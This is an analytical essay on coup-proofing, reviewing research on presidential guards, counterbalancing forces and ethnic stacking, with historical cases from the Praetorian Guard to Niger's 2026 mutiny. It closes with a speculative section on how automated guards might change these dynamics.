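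Soldiers don't always follow their commanders, however, and Saddam did not assume that his would. If each guard decided for himself, the loyal core would have to include most of the men Saddam kept closest to him. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Service together had between 20,000 and 36,000 members, or about one Iraqi in 1,000. The number of loyal people he needed was between about fifty and that total, and it probably changed during a crisis as soldiers learned what their comrades were doing.

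A ruler can replace any one police officer but needs most of them to keep working. A country of 20 million people with 2.3 police officers per 1,000 has 46,000 officers, and a guard of 2,500 could not take over their beats.

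## Whether parallel forces and ethnic stacking prevent coups

A ruler with a loyal guard can still lose power, so political scientists have compared rulers who had such forces with rulers who did not, across many countries and several decades. A guard could protect a ruler by discouraging officers from attempting a coup or by making their attempt fail. There is fairly good evidence that guards make coups fail, and much weaker evidence that they discourage attempts.

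### Why coups against rival forces fail

De Bruin used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. For each force she recorded who supervised it, who served in it, what equipment it had and where the government stationed it. She told Hamilton College that a force counts if it reports to the regime outside the military chain of command and can reach the places that plotters have to seize, which would exclude a frontier police force far from the capital.

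De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, combined these data with 16 case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. The army's strength probably does not explain this result. A strong army might both win more of its coups and frighten a ruler into building rival forces, but according to The Strategy Bridge, she found that military strength was only weakly correlated with coup success and with counterbalancing.

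She tested two explanations for it. The first is that rival forces make a plot hard to organise. Officers in a single army meet all the time without attracting suspicion, but the commanders of separate forces rarely do, so plotters may have to announce a coup without the other forces' agreement and hope that they accept it.

Her case studies best fit the second explanation, that members of a rival force fight because a new ruler might disband it to keep the old ruler from using it to regain power. Her statistics on coup attempts also support this explanation. If rival forces worked mainly by making plots hard to organise, rulers who had them should have faced fewer attempts, but she found that they did not.

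Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues instead that counterbalancing undermines the army's ability to attempt a coup, partly by making coordination within the military harder. The two scholars may disagree partly because they measure rival forces differently. Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg, called De Bruin's book the most comprehensive account so far of whether counterbalancing works, but would have liked a more game-theoretic treatment of her argument.

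### New forces can provoke coups

De Bruin found that rulers who already had rival forces faced about as many coup attempts as those who did not, but rulers who created a new force were more likely to face an attempt in the following year. She attributes the added risk to resentment among soldiers who see money and status going to the new force.

The type of force seems to matter. De Bruin compared four governments that created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Sierra Leone and Cuba built paramilitary police and avoided a successful coup. Ghana created a presidential guard and Mali created a popular militia, and both governments fell to coups. When she divided her larger dataset by type, new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. New presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. They may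 still raise the risk, since dividing the data leaves fewer cases of each type and makes small effects hard to detect.

A made-up example shows how the two findings combine. Suppose a ruler has a 4 percent chance of facing a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 2 percent. He creates a new force, which cuts the chance of success to 30 percent but raises the chance of an attempt to 6 percent for one year. His risk that year is 1.8 percent, only slightly lower. If the army's resentment then fades and the chance of an attempt returns to 4 percent, his risk falls to 1.2 percent. If the new force had instead doubled the chance of an attempt to 8 percent, his first-year risk would have been 2.4 percent, higher than before he created it.

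Resistance that stops a quick coup can also start a longer conflict. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when the government has an armed counterweight, because each side then has troops to fight with.

Powell's 2017 study of authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011 found that heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but not otherwise. Powell argues that these regimes often have well-armed, well-trained units that could fight rebels, but a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send them away from the capital. Saddam Hussein faced the same choice in 1980, when he sent one of his units back to Baghdad.

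### Presidential guards and the capture of the leader

A presidential guard has a narrower job than a militia or a police force. It has to keep plotters from reaching the leader. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) tests whether guards do this and whether it affects the outcome, using 387 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2017. The plotters succeeded in 193 of them, meaning they held power for at least seven days.

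He used radio reports, newspapers, biographies and histories to work out whether the plotters in each attempt detained the leader at any point. He counted leaders as captured even if they later escaped or died in captivity, but not if plotters surrounded them and never seized them.

Matthews then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once. He allowed for whether a general led the coup, whether the country was a democracy, its income and economic growth, the size and funding of its army, and the time since its last coup. With these factors held constant, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84 percent chance of success, compared with about 25 percent for those who failed to capture him.

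A presidential guard made plotters much less likely to capture the leader, as the table shows. Generals were better than other plotters at capturing leaders, but a guard reduced their chances by about the same amount.

| Type of coup attempt | Chance of capturing the leader without a presidential guard | Chance with a presidential guard |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attempt | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Led by a general | 68.8% | 39.3% |

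These estimates give a rough idea of how much a guard might help a ruler. If it affected the outcome only by preventing capture, a typical coup's chance of success without a guard would be

0.556 × 0.84 + 0.444 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58.

With a guard, it would be

0.281 × 0.84 + 0.719 × 0.25 ≈ 0.42.

This calculation, which is not Matthews's own, may overstate the benefit. He counted captures at any point in a coup, and plotters who are already winning can arrest a leader more easily, so some captures may have resulted from the coup's success rather than caused it. But a guard might also help in ways unrelated to capture, such as making officers elsewhere doubt that the coup will work.

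Matthews also left out coups that the presidential guard helped to plan and coups that took place while the leader was abroad. The first exclusion makes sense for his question, because a guard can't protect a leader from a coup that it is staging. But it means his figures describe only guards that did not join the plot. A ruler deciding whether to create a guard also has to consider the chance that it will turn on him.

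Matthews found that the total number of rival forces did not significantly affect a coup's chance of success after accounting for whether the leader was captured. This doesn't necessarily contradict De Bruin, because if rival forces work partly by keeping the leader free, controlling for his capture hides part of their effect. Matthews also had data on rival forces for only some of the coups. He suggests that a force designed for a specific task may matter more than having many forces. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh, for example, had a militia of 30,000 but no presidential guard when army officers killed him at his home in 1975.

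### Generals and junior officers

The effect of a rival force may also depend on who is plotting. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa using data on the plotters, public spending and officers' pay. They separated coups by elite officers, who belong to the regime's political elite, from coups by combat officers, whom King's College London's *Dr Eibl publishes new article exploring coups d’état* describes as junior and middle-ranking.

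Counterbalancing and a larger share of public spending on defence did more to prevent coups by elite officers than by combat officers. One plausible reason is that generals need other commanders to cooperate, and rival forces make that harder to secure. A major or colonel commands troops directly and can strike with a few units before other commanders have to choose a side. Albrecht and Eibl found that higher social spending reduced the risk of coups by combat officers. Political liberalisation also made combat officers less likely to attempt a coup, but made elite officers more likely to.

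This suggests that no single measure can protect a ruler from every plot. A junior officer may be angry about conditions in the country, and a better-armed palace guard does not change those conditions, though it may still defeat him when he acts. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz have since extended the distinction worldwide with data on coups "from above" and "from below".

Albrecht is more sceptical about coup-proofing in general. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, he used data on the same region from 1950 to 2013 and found that coups had become less common, but that an individual ruler's risk of being overthrown by one while in office had stayed the same, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Plotters tended to act either just after a change of power or when a ruler had been in office so long that people expected him to go. The decline in coups that Quinlivan observed in Iraq and Syria may therefore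 be weaker evidence that their precautions worked than it seems.

### Filling an army with one ethnic group

Ethnic stacking poses a different problem, because a ruler usually inherits an army with officers from many groups. To stack it, he has to dismiss officers from other groups or stop promoting them, and they can see this happening while they still have their weapons.

In *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016), a study of African countries since independence, Kristen Harkness found that rulers provoke coup attempts when they try to build or dismantle an ethnic army. A new leader may want to restructure an army that a predecessor from another ethnic group had filled with members of that group, and its officers resist to protect their positions.

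Stacking may still make a ruler safer once it is complete, because the officers with the strongest reasons to remove him are gone and those who remain have much to lose if another group takes power. Hafez al-Asad had this advantage in Syria, where Alawites already held nearly all the main positions when he took over. A ruler who starts with a mixed army has to survive the transition first. Harkness's finding concerns periods of change, so it does not show that an already stacked army endangers its ruler.

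An ethnic group that loses its place in the army can still rebel. In *The Enemy Within* (2011), Philip Roessler argued that African rulers often exclude rival ethnic groups from power because they fear those groups' leaders will use their positions to stage a coup. He gathered data on the ethnicity of participants in coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa, and found that groups excluded from the central government were less likely to carry out a successful coup but more likely to start a civil war.

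This can be a reasonable exchange for the ruler, because a coup can remove him overnight, while a rebellion in a distant province may never reach the capital. But the rebellion can harm the rest of the country far more than a coup would. A ruler who excludes a group also loses its leaders' help in controlling their own people, so he has to rely more on force in their areas. As the earlier Syria calculation showed, a minority regime does not have enough men of its own to do this everywhere.

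### The cost in fighting power

Rulers often pay for protection against a coup with weaker performance in war. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt measured this cost in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011). They represented counterbalancing by the effective number of military organisations able to fight on the ground. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the country's ground forces that belong to each organisation, the effective number is

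N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …).

N is 1 for a country with one army and 2 for a country with two equal forces. A small second force raises N only slightly. Calculated from Quinlivan's counts of divisions and brigades for 1998 instead of troop numbers, N is about 2.0 for Saudi Arabia, 1.6 for Iraq and 1.4 for Syria. The formula measures how far a ruler has divided his forces, but not whom they answer to, how loyal they are, how well they fight or where they are.

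Pilster and Böhmelt compared the division of each side's forces with its loss-exchange ratio, the number of its own soldiers lost for each enemy soldier lost. The more a country had divided its forces relative to its opponent, the worse its ratio was. According to Powell, division hurts an army because it takes money and equipment away from the regular forces and makes it harder for different parts of the military to work together.

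Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines how measures to prevent coups weaken armies. It compares how North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their war in the 1980s, promoted officers, trained troops, arranged the chain of command and let units share information. Rulers who mainly feared coups promoted loyal men, restricted realistic training, required even minor decisions to go through the top, and discouraged officers from talking to one another. Each of these measures makes a coup harder to organise but also makes the army less effective in battle.

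Some of her comparisons are between units of the same army, or between the same units a few years apart, so differences in national wealth or culture can't easily explain the results. South Vietnam's army generally fought poorly, but its 1st Division, which faced fewer of these restrictions, fought much better. Iraq's forces improved late in the war with Iran, after Saddam relaxed his controls over some units, including the Republican Guard.

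The harm to military performance therefore depends on which units a ruler restricts. Quinlivan found that parallel units were often better trained than the regular army, but the army can still perform worse overall because a ruler can keep his best troops near the palace. Researchers are still working out how geography affects this. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing changes the effect of distance from the capital on how well government troops fight.

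### Rulers who fear coups build guards

The main weakness of this research is that rulers who expect trouble from their armies are more likely to build guard forces, and also more likely to face coups whether or not they build them. De Bruin argues that new forces provoke coup attempts, but The Strategy Bridge notes that she acknowledges this problem. Her data cannot rule out that danger prompted both the new force and the attempt.

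A simple comparison of rulers with and without guards could be misleading. Suppose that 100 rulers each have a 10 percent chance of facing a coup attempt in a given year, and another 100 each have a 2 percent chance. A guard reduces either risk by a fifth. Eighty of the high-risk rulers have guards, but only ten of the low-risk rulers do. The 90 rulers with guards would face about 6.6 attempts a year, or 7.3 for every 100 rulers. The 110 without guards would face 3.8, or 3.5 for every 100. Guards would appear to double the risk of an attempt, although in this example they reduce it.

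Researchers can allow for measurable signs of danger, such as recent coups or poverty, but not for rumours that only the ruler has heard. Officers who know that a ruler has a strong guard may attempt a coup only if they have prepared very well, which would make guards seem less effective at defeating coups than they are. But a ruler who has held power long enough to build several forces may be skilful or popular, which would make his forces seem more effective than they are.

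Revolutions raise a similar difficulty. Matthews found that coups were less likely to succeed in the three years after a revolution. Revolutionary governments often create new armed forces, but they may also have committed followers and a weakened old army, and either could make a coup fail without a guard. Matthews also used a two-stage model, which first estimates whether officers will attempt a coup and then whether they will capture the leader. His main findings held in nearly all the alternative versions he tried.

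In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2025, Kyzym asked how dictators manage to divide their security forces when the army might retaliate. He argued that they are more likely to do it just after a coup has failed. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In a hypothetical case where the effective number of forces rose from 1.4 to 1.7 in regimes that had survived a coup attempt, and from 1.4 to 1.5 in similar regimes that had not faced one, the estimated effect would be 0.2. Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate effect, and used Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples.

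The design removes fixed differences between the two groups but assumes they would otherwise have changed in the same way. If rulers who survive coups were already planning to divide their forces, the estimate would be too high.

Kyzym's result helps explain why rulers keep creating new forces even though De Bruin found such forces dangerous. After a failed coup, a ruler can dismiss or arrest hostile officers, and the rest have just seen a plot fail. He may then be able to create a rival force that would have provoked a coup a year earlier. But a failed coup also shows that some officers wanted him gone, so another attempt would not be surprising even if he created no new force.

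### Applying the findings to machines

These studies all concern human forces. Results that depend on weapons, position or money would also apply to an automated guard, but those that depend on what the guards want would not.

Matthews's finding about capture would probably apply best to an automated guard. A presidential guard protects a leader because it is armed, close to him and outside the army's command, and an automated guard could be all three. A guard that could react immediately at any hour might be especially useful, because plotters rely on surprise. But Matthews's figures exclude guards that helped plan the coup, so they would apply to an automated guard only if its controllers stayed out of the plot, and they do not show how often that would happen.

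De Bruin's main explanation would not apply directly to machines, because they would not fear a new ruler. The fear would have to come from their controllers, whom the new ruler might well keep on. But plotters respond to the resistance they expect, whatever its cause. An automated guard could make their coup just as unlikely to succeed if they believed that it would fire and that nobody would switch it off.

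The regular army would still resent an automated guard, and that resentment leads to new coup attempts. The guard would cost money that the army might otherwise have had. Army officers would have no better-paid, faster-promoted guardsmen to envy, which could reduce their anger, but they might see the machines as the first step towards replacing them all. The presidential guards in De Bruin's data did not provoke significantly more coup attempts, but none of them threatened to make the rest of the army unnecessary.

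The effect of machines on the risk of civil war is harder to predict. Singh found that soldiers' fear of starting one sometimes stops them from fighting one another. Machines would not have this fear, so a confrontation that human soldiers might have settled by talking could become a battle. If the guard were strong enough to win in an hour, the fighting might also end sooner. Powell's finding would matter less if a ruler had enough machines to guard the capital and fight rebels at the same time. With only a few, he would have the same reason as any other frightened ruler to keep them at home.

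An automated guard could spare a ruler the danger of stacking the army with his own ethnic group. Harkness found that the danger came from pushing out officers of other groups, and a ruler who no longer relied on the army to prevent coups could leave those officers in place. The implications of Roessler's argument are less certain. In his account, rulers exclude rival groups because they fear a coup from inside the government. A ruler who felt safe might be more willing to share offices with them, but he would also need their cooperation less and might share nothing.

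A ruler would not need to impose the restrictions that Talmadge describes on the machines, and if he trusted the machines he could also let the regular army train properly. But he would still be dividing his money between two forces that would have to work together in a war. If he feared that the machines' operators would plot, he might also stop them from sharing information freely, which would bring back some of the same restrictions.

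If rulers buy automated guards for the same reasons they have created human ones, many of the first buyers will have just survived a coup attempt. They will be in unusual danger from their own officers, so simply counting the coups against them would make the machines look less useful than they were.

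## When guard forces held, stood aside or turned on the ruler

Niger's presidential guard has intervened in three struggles for power in less than six years. In March 2021 it fought off soldiers attempting a coup two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president. In July 2023 it surrounded Bazoum's house and took him prisoner. In August 2026 it defended the country's new ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, against mutinous soldiers. Tiani commanded the guard in 2021 and 2023, and it acted in his interest all three times.

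These cases show who decided what the guards would do, how many people had to go along with the decision, and why they did. They can't show how often guards fail, because guards that turn on their rulers attract more attention than guards that never have to act.

### Guards that turned on the ruler

In March 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the Roman emperor Pertinax, less than three months after he came to power. According to Herodian (1961 translation), a Greek historian who lived through the period, only the praetorians were unhappy under Pertinax. He had ordered them to curb their arrogant treatment of the people and forbidden them to carry axes, and they missed the violence and looting of earlier days. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, writes in *Roman History* (1927 translation) that about 200 of the bolder guardsmen marched on the palace and killed Pertinax when he went out to reason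 with them. Several thousand other guardsmen took no part, but they did not punish the killers.

Herodian writes that when the praetorians saw that nobody dared to avenge Pertinax, they sent the men with the loudest voices up onto the walls of their camp to announce that the empire was for sale. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, bid from inside the camp, and a rich senator named Didius Julianus shouted his offers from outside. Perseids' *Didius Salvius Julianus* describes the soldiers reporting each man's bid to the other until Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier. Julianus won by promising 25,000, but paid 30,000 according to ToposText's *Scriptores Historia Augusta, Didius Julianus*, a translation of a late Roman biography. At that rate, a guard of 5,000 to 10,000 men would have received 150 to 300 million sesterces.

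The praetorians who sold Julianus the throne could not protect him. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, told his soldiers that the praetorians were disloyal and that he would go to Rome to avenge Pertinax. As Severus approached, Julianus lost his supporters, and a soldier killed him on 1 June, according to Dickinson College Commentaries, after a reign of 66 days. Severus then captured the praetorians by a trick, according to Herodian, and replaced them with men from his own legions.

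In Cameroon, the guard turned on a president who had inherited it. Ahmadou Ahidjo, a northerner, resigned in 1982 in favour of his prime minister, Paul Biya, a southerner. The two men soon fell out, and Biya still had a Republican Guard full of northerners. In April 1984, reportedly after Biya had ordered northern guardsmen transferred away from the palace, the guard tried to overthrow him. Loyal army units defeated it in several days of fighting, and the government executed 35 guardsmen. Many people accused Ahidjo of involvement. Biya created a new Presidential Guard that reported directly to him, filled it largely from the Bulu, a southern people, and was still president more than forty years later.

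Bazoum also inherited his guard. His predecessor, Mahamadou Issoufou, had told Tiani to turn it into a powerful, well-armed force, according to *Niger coup underscores dangers of presidential guards* (2023) in ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. Bazoum cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700, though Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023) put its strength at 2,000 at the time of the coup. He also reportedly planned to retire Tiani within days.

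Reuters' *Analysts* reconstructs what happened from 15 interviews with officials and politicians. Tiani feared dismissal and sounded out only a few other commanders. He waited until large numbers of troops had left the capital, Niamey, for Independence Day celebrations in Diffa, a 20-hour drive away. On the morning of 26 July his men surrounded Bazoum's residence, which stood inside the guard's compound. Bazoum went into his safe room and came out several hours later, when it was clear that nobody was coming to rescue him.

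The guard was still outnumbered. Janes reported the presidency's announcement that the army and the National Guard, a separate force, were ready to attack. National Guard troops took up positions around the compound. Meanwhile, Tiani sent General Salifou Mody, whom Bazoum had dismissed as chief of staff, to win over the other services. At about nine that evening, ten officers from nearly every branch of the security forces, including the second-in-command of the National Guard, announced Bazoum's removal on television. The next day the army command backed the coup to avoid "a deadly confrontation between the different forces", according to a statement quoted in The African's *Niger army backs coup to prevent bloodbath* (2023). The National Guard then lifted its siege.

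One man decided to turn on the president, a few hundred soldiers carried out his orders, and perhaps a dozen senior officers made the coup succeed by accepting it. This fits Singh's account of coups as coordination games. Crisis Group points out that in Niger's coups of 1999 and 2010, one branch also seized power and the others joined it, supposedly to avoid fighting. Officers in Niamey therefore had precedents for expecting one another to give way.

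Gabon's Republican Guard turned a month later, on 30 August 2023. Its commander, General Brice Oligui Nguema, arrested President Ali Bongo immediately after officials declared him the winner of a disputed election. *Coup in Gabon, but Lacking Real Change*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, concludes that the move looked planned. DW's *Gabon* notes that the armed forces had never firmly turned on the Bongo family since it took power in 1967. When a handful of soldiers announced Ali Bongo's overthrow in January 2019, security forces stopped them the same morning.

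Oligui Nguema's reasons are less clear than Tiani's. The Conversation's *Gabon coup has been years in the making* points to the stroke Bongo suffered in 2018, the example of other African coups, and a struggle between the general and Bongo's wife, who people believed was preparing their son to succeed his father. Public anger at the Bongos also helped, and crowds danced in the streets after the coup. Kinship may also have failed to keep the general loyal, though sources disagree about whether he was related to the president. PISM calls him a relative, while The Conversation's *Gabon coup* says he does not appear to be one.

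### Parallel forces that became rivals

Rifaat al-Asad used the parallel force he commanded to try to succeed his brother, Syria's president Hafez al-Asad, while Hafez was still alive. Hafez had created the force, the Defense Companies, to protect airfields and important government buildings around Damascus from the army, and had put Rifaat in command. By 1982 the Defense Companies had four brigades, three of them armoured, and priority in receiving Syria's newest tanks.

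Many people thought Asad was dying during his slow recovery from the illness of late 1983. According to Quinlivan, Asad reportedly ordered other forces to the capital once he came to suspect his brother Rifaat. On the night of 26 February 1984, the Special Forces, under General Ali Haydar, and the Republican Guard deployed in Damascus, supported by parts of the 3rd Armoured Division. Both sides then waited for more than a month without a battle. During that time, the Murshidi sheikhs reportedly pulled their followers out of Rifaat's force.

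On 30 March Rifaat ordered his troops into Damascus in force. The two brothers met, Rifaat accepted that Hafez was still in charge, and the troops went back to barracks. In late May Hafez put Rifaat and other senior officers on a plane to Moscow and told them to wait for instructions. He later called the others home, but Rifaat went into a comfortable exile in Geneva. Hafez then cut the Defense Companies down to an ordinary army division on ordinary army pay, and some of the soldiers, probably reliable Alawites, transferred to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

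Tens of thousands of men were under arms, but the outcome depended on two brothers, a few commanders and some religious leaders. Asad survived because he had built more than one parallel force and the commanders of those his brother did not control stayed with him.

Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, also had several rival forces, but they did not prevent his overthrow. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from militias that had fought for it in Darfur. Their commander was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, whom Bashir reportedly liked to call "my protector". After months of protests, the army, the intelligence service and the RSF all abandoned Bashir, and the generals removed him on 11 April 2019. Hemedti became deputy head of the military council that replaced Bashir. On 3 June men from the RSF led an attack on a protest camp in Khartoum that killed more than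 100 people.

In October 2021 Hemedti and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, together overthrew the civilian-led government they had been sharing power with. They then fell out over a plan to merge the RSF into the army. Burhan wanted the merger within about two years, while Hemedti wanted ten. The RSF had perhaps 100,000 men by then and its own income from gold, so Hemedti did not need the state to keep his force together. On 15 April 2023 war broke out between the army and the RSF, Bashir's former parallel force.

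The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, also rebelled when the state tried to absorb it. Wagner was nominally private, but the Russian government paid for it and it fought outside the army's chain of command. On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused, and on the night of 23 June he led his men out of Ukraine. They seized the headquarters of Russia's southern military district in Rostov-on-Don without a serious fight, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft.

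Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, although British intelligence reportedly counted only about 8,000. He said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and denied that he was attempting a coup. He called off the march after a day, under a deal negotiated by the president of Belarus, and died in a plane crash two months later. Few soldiers on the ground resisted him, but hardly any joined him. By Singh's logic, a few thousand men could not win unless other commanders came to expect them to.

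### Guards that held

The guard of President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam defended him in two coups but saved him in only one. On 11 November 1960 paratroopers attacked his palace in Saigon after their officers told them that the guard had mutinied and captured him. The roughly sixty guardsmen inside held out even after the attackers brought in more men and then five armoured vehicles. Diem kept negotiating while loyal troops drove to the capital, and the coup collapsed when they arrived.

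In November 1963 most of the senior generals were in the plot, so no troops came to relieve the guard. Artillery and armour of the army's 5th Division reduced the guard's barracks to rubble. About 150 guardsmen defended the palace with machine guns and tanks through the night, until Diem ordered them to surrender. The guard lost four dead and 44 injured. Rebel officers then had Diem killed. His guard was as loyal as in 1960 and had more than twice as many men at the palace, but the army outside had changed sides.

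Early on 29 August 2026, soldiers seized part of Air Base 101, beside Niamey's airport, and attacked Niger's presidential palace and state television station. *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (The National, 2026) cites state media reports of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", while *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (Bénin Web TV, 2026) reports dozens, mostly from the special forces. The presidential guard drove them away from the palace, a security source told AFP (Ehigiator, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, 2026). Three of the guard's non-commissioned officers died, according to Sahara Media.

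Retaking the base was harder, and the guard had help from Russia's Africa Corps, a paramilitary force controlled by the Kremlin that has its headquarters there. The Russian ambassador confirmed that Niger had asked the corps for help, according to Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026). The Russians used drones and joined in the fighting, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'AES* (2026). Only 200 to 300 of them were stationed in Niger. As far as has been reported, the guard defended the palace without them, so they probably did more to speed the regime's victory than to ensure its survival.

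The guard had good reason to fight, because its members could expect to lose their privileges if the mutineers won, whatever the mutineers wanted. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) contrasts Niger's presidential guard, which had the best equipment and the most comfortable postings, with regular units that were losing men to jihadist groups. The mutineers came mainly from the front line, and Asharq Al-Awsat reports that their pay was months late. Their exact aims are still uncertain, and Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautions that the public evidence does not yet establish an organised plan to seize power.

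After officers took power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, they disarmed troops loyal to the former president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, according to The Point's *Guinea Bissau junta disarms troops loyal to former president Embalo*. The newspaper's claim that Embaló staged the coup against himself is unconfirmed.

In Niger, the guard's privileges gave its members a reason to fight, but also gave front-line soldiers a reason to rebel. In September Tiani replaced his chief of staff, but changing generals does not give soldiers the ammunition or reinforcements they lack. A ruler can also dismiss a few plotters more easily than whole units holding a front line.

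### The uprisings of 2011

In 2011 mass protests rather than coup plots threatened the rulers of several Arab countries, and armies had to decide whether to shoot civilians. Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, had favoured the police over the country's small army. Neither the army nor his presidential guard kept him in power, and he flew to Saudi Arabia on 14 January. That afternoon the commander of a police anti-terrorism unit had taken a small team to the airport and detained members of Ben Ali's wife's family, apparently without orders.

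In Egypt the police lost control of the streets on 28 January, and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people. The Republican Guard protected the presidential palace and the television building but did not attack the demonstrators outside. On 11 February the generals took power themselves. They kept their ranks, businesses and budgets, which broadly fits Paine's argument about capable armies.

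Bahrain's forces obeyed the king. The ruling family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia, but the government recruited its soldiers and police mainly from Sunnis, including many from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries. About 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived on 14 March 2011, and two days later Bahraini forces cleared the protesters from their camp in the capital. The Saudi and Emirati forces mostly guarded important sites, but their presence showed that the king's neighbours would act to keep him in power.

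Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya split in 2011. Many units in the east changed sides or dissolved within days, and the interior minister, General Abdul Fatah Younis, joined the rebels. The best-equipped brigades, including one commanded by Gaddafi's son Khamis, stayed loyal and were close to recapturing Benghazi when foreign air forces intervened on 19 March. NATO-backed rebels did not capture Tripoli until August, and they killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

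Syrian soldiers deserted in large numbers, but mostly one by one or in small groups. The great majority of deserters were Sunnis, and many were conscripts. Most senior officers stayed, and no whole division defected. Bashar al-Asad relied heavily on units with many Alawites, such as the Republican Guard and the 4th Armoured Division, which his brother Maher dominated. He kept many other troops in barracks because he could not trust them on the streets.

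Eva Bellin (2012), in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, explained these differences partly by how each army was organised. Officers in Egypt and Tunisia belonged to institutions with their own rules and careers, so they could imagine a future without the president. Where family, sect or tribe determined who commanded, officers expected to fall with the ruler. She also thought the size and composition of the crowds mattered, because an army that shot at a large, peaceful crowd drawn from every part of society would have lost much of its discipline and public respect.

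*Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010), which Theodore McLauchlin published just before the uprisings, argues that rewards to individual officers work only while the officers expect the ruler to stay in power and keep rewarding them, so this kind of loyalty can fail suddenly. It also argues that favouring one ethnic group produces steadier loyalty within that group but gives everyone else a reason to leave. Syria in 2011 fits this closely, since favouritism gave the regime a core that would fight and an army that it could not fully use.

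Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, separated the choices of commanders from those of their soldiers. A general may stay loyal while his men desert, as happened in Syria, or he may decide for the whole army, as in Egypt. This distinction helps correct explanations that treat an army as a single actor.

A few cases aren't enough to show which explanation is best, especially because the countries differed in other ways. Bahrain had foreign troops in the country and Syria had support from Iran and later Russia, while Gaddafi faced NATO. But ethnic stacking seemed to make the favoured units more willing to fight a popular uprising, at least while they thought they could win.

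### Syria's army dissolves

By 2024 Asad's forces had survived more than a decade of civil war. On 27 November a rebel coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in the north-west. It took Aleppo within three days, Hama on 5 December and Homs on the night of 7 December. On 8 December Asad fled to Moscow and rebels entered Damascus. His most trusted units had stood with him in 2011, but they made no serious attempt to defend the capital.

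Thousands of soldiers took off their uniforms and went home with little organisation, and several thousand crossed into Iraq. Years of war and inflation had cut an ordinary soldier's pay to a few tens of dollars a month. On 4 December Asad ordered a 50 percent rise for career soldiers, but it came far too late. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him, had just lost much of its leadership in a war with Israel. Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, and Iran began to withdraw its officers.

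Alawites still held the most important commands and had at least as much to fear from a Sunni Islamist victory as in 2011, but sharing Asad's sect did not keep them fighting once they expected to lose. Some may also have believed the rebels' promises not to take revenge on ordinary soldiers and minorities. Asad told few people that he was leaving, and by most accounts his last order to the army was to stop fighting, which most of it had already done.

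### Which failures machines would prevent

These forces failed for four main reasons, which often occurred together. A commander wanted power or feared losing it, soldiers refused to obey, a patron or the pay disappeared, or a stronger force defeated the guard. The table gives the main reason in each case.

| Force | Who decided | How many acted | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetorian Guard, 193 | Guardsmen | About 200 | Refusal in the ranks |
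| Defense Companies, Syria, 1984 | Their commander | Four brigades | Commander's ambition |
| Republican Guard, Cameroon, 1984 | Northern officers and guardsmen | Much of the guard | Loss of a patron |
| Presidential Guard, South Vietnam, 1963 | Generals outside the guard | Most of the army near Saigon | Defeat by a stronger force |
| Gaddafi's brigades, Libya, 2011 | Rebels and foreign governments | Thousands of rebels and NATO aircraft | Defeat by a stronger force |
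| RSF, Sudan, 2019–2023 | Its commander | Up to 100,000 | Commander's ambition |
| Wagner, Russia, 2023 | Its head | 8,000–25,000 | Commander's ambition |
| Presidential guard, Niger, 2023 | Its commander | 700–2,000 | Commander's ambition |
| Republican Guard, Gabon, 2023 | Its commander | Up to about 2,500 | Commander's ambition |
| Asad's army, Syria, 2024 | Soldiers and officers, mostly one by one | Tens of thousands | Loss of patrons and pay |

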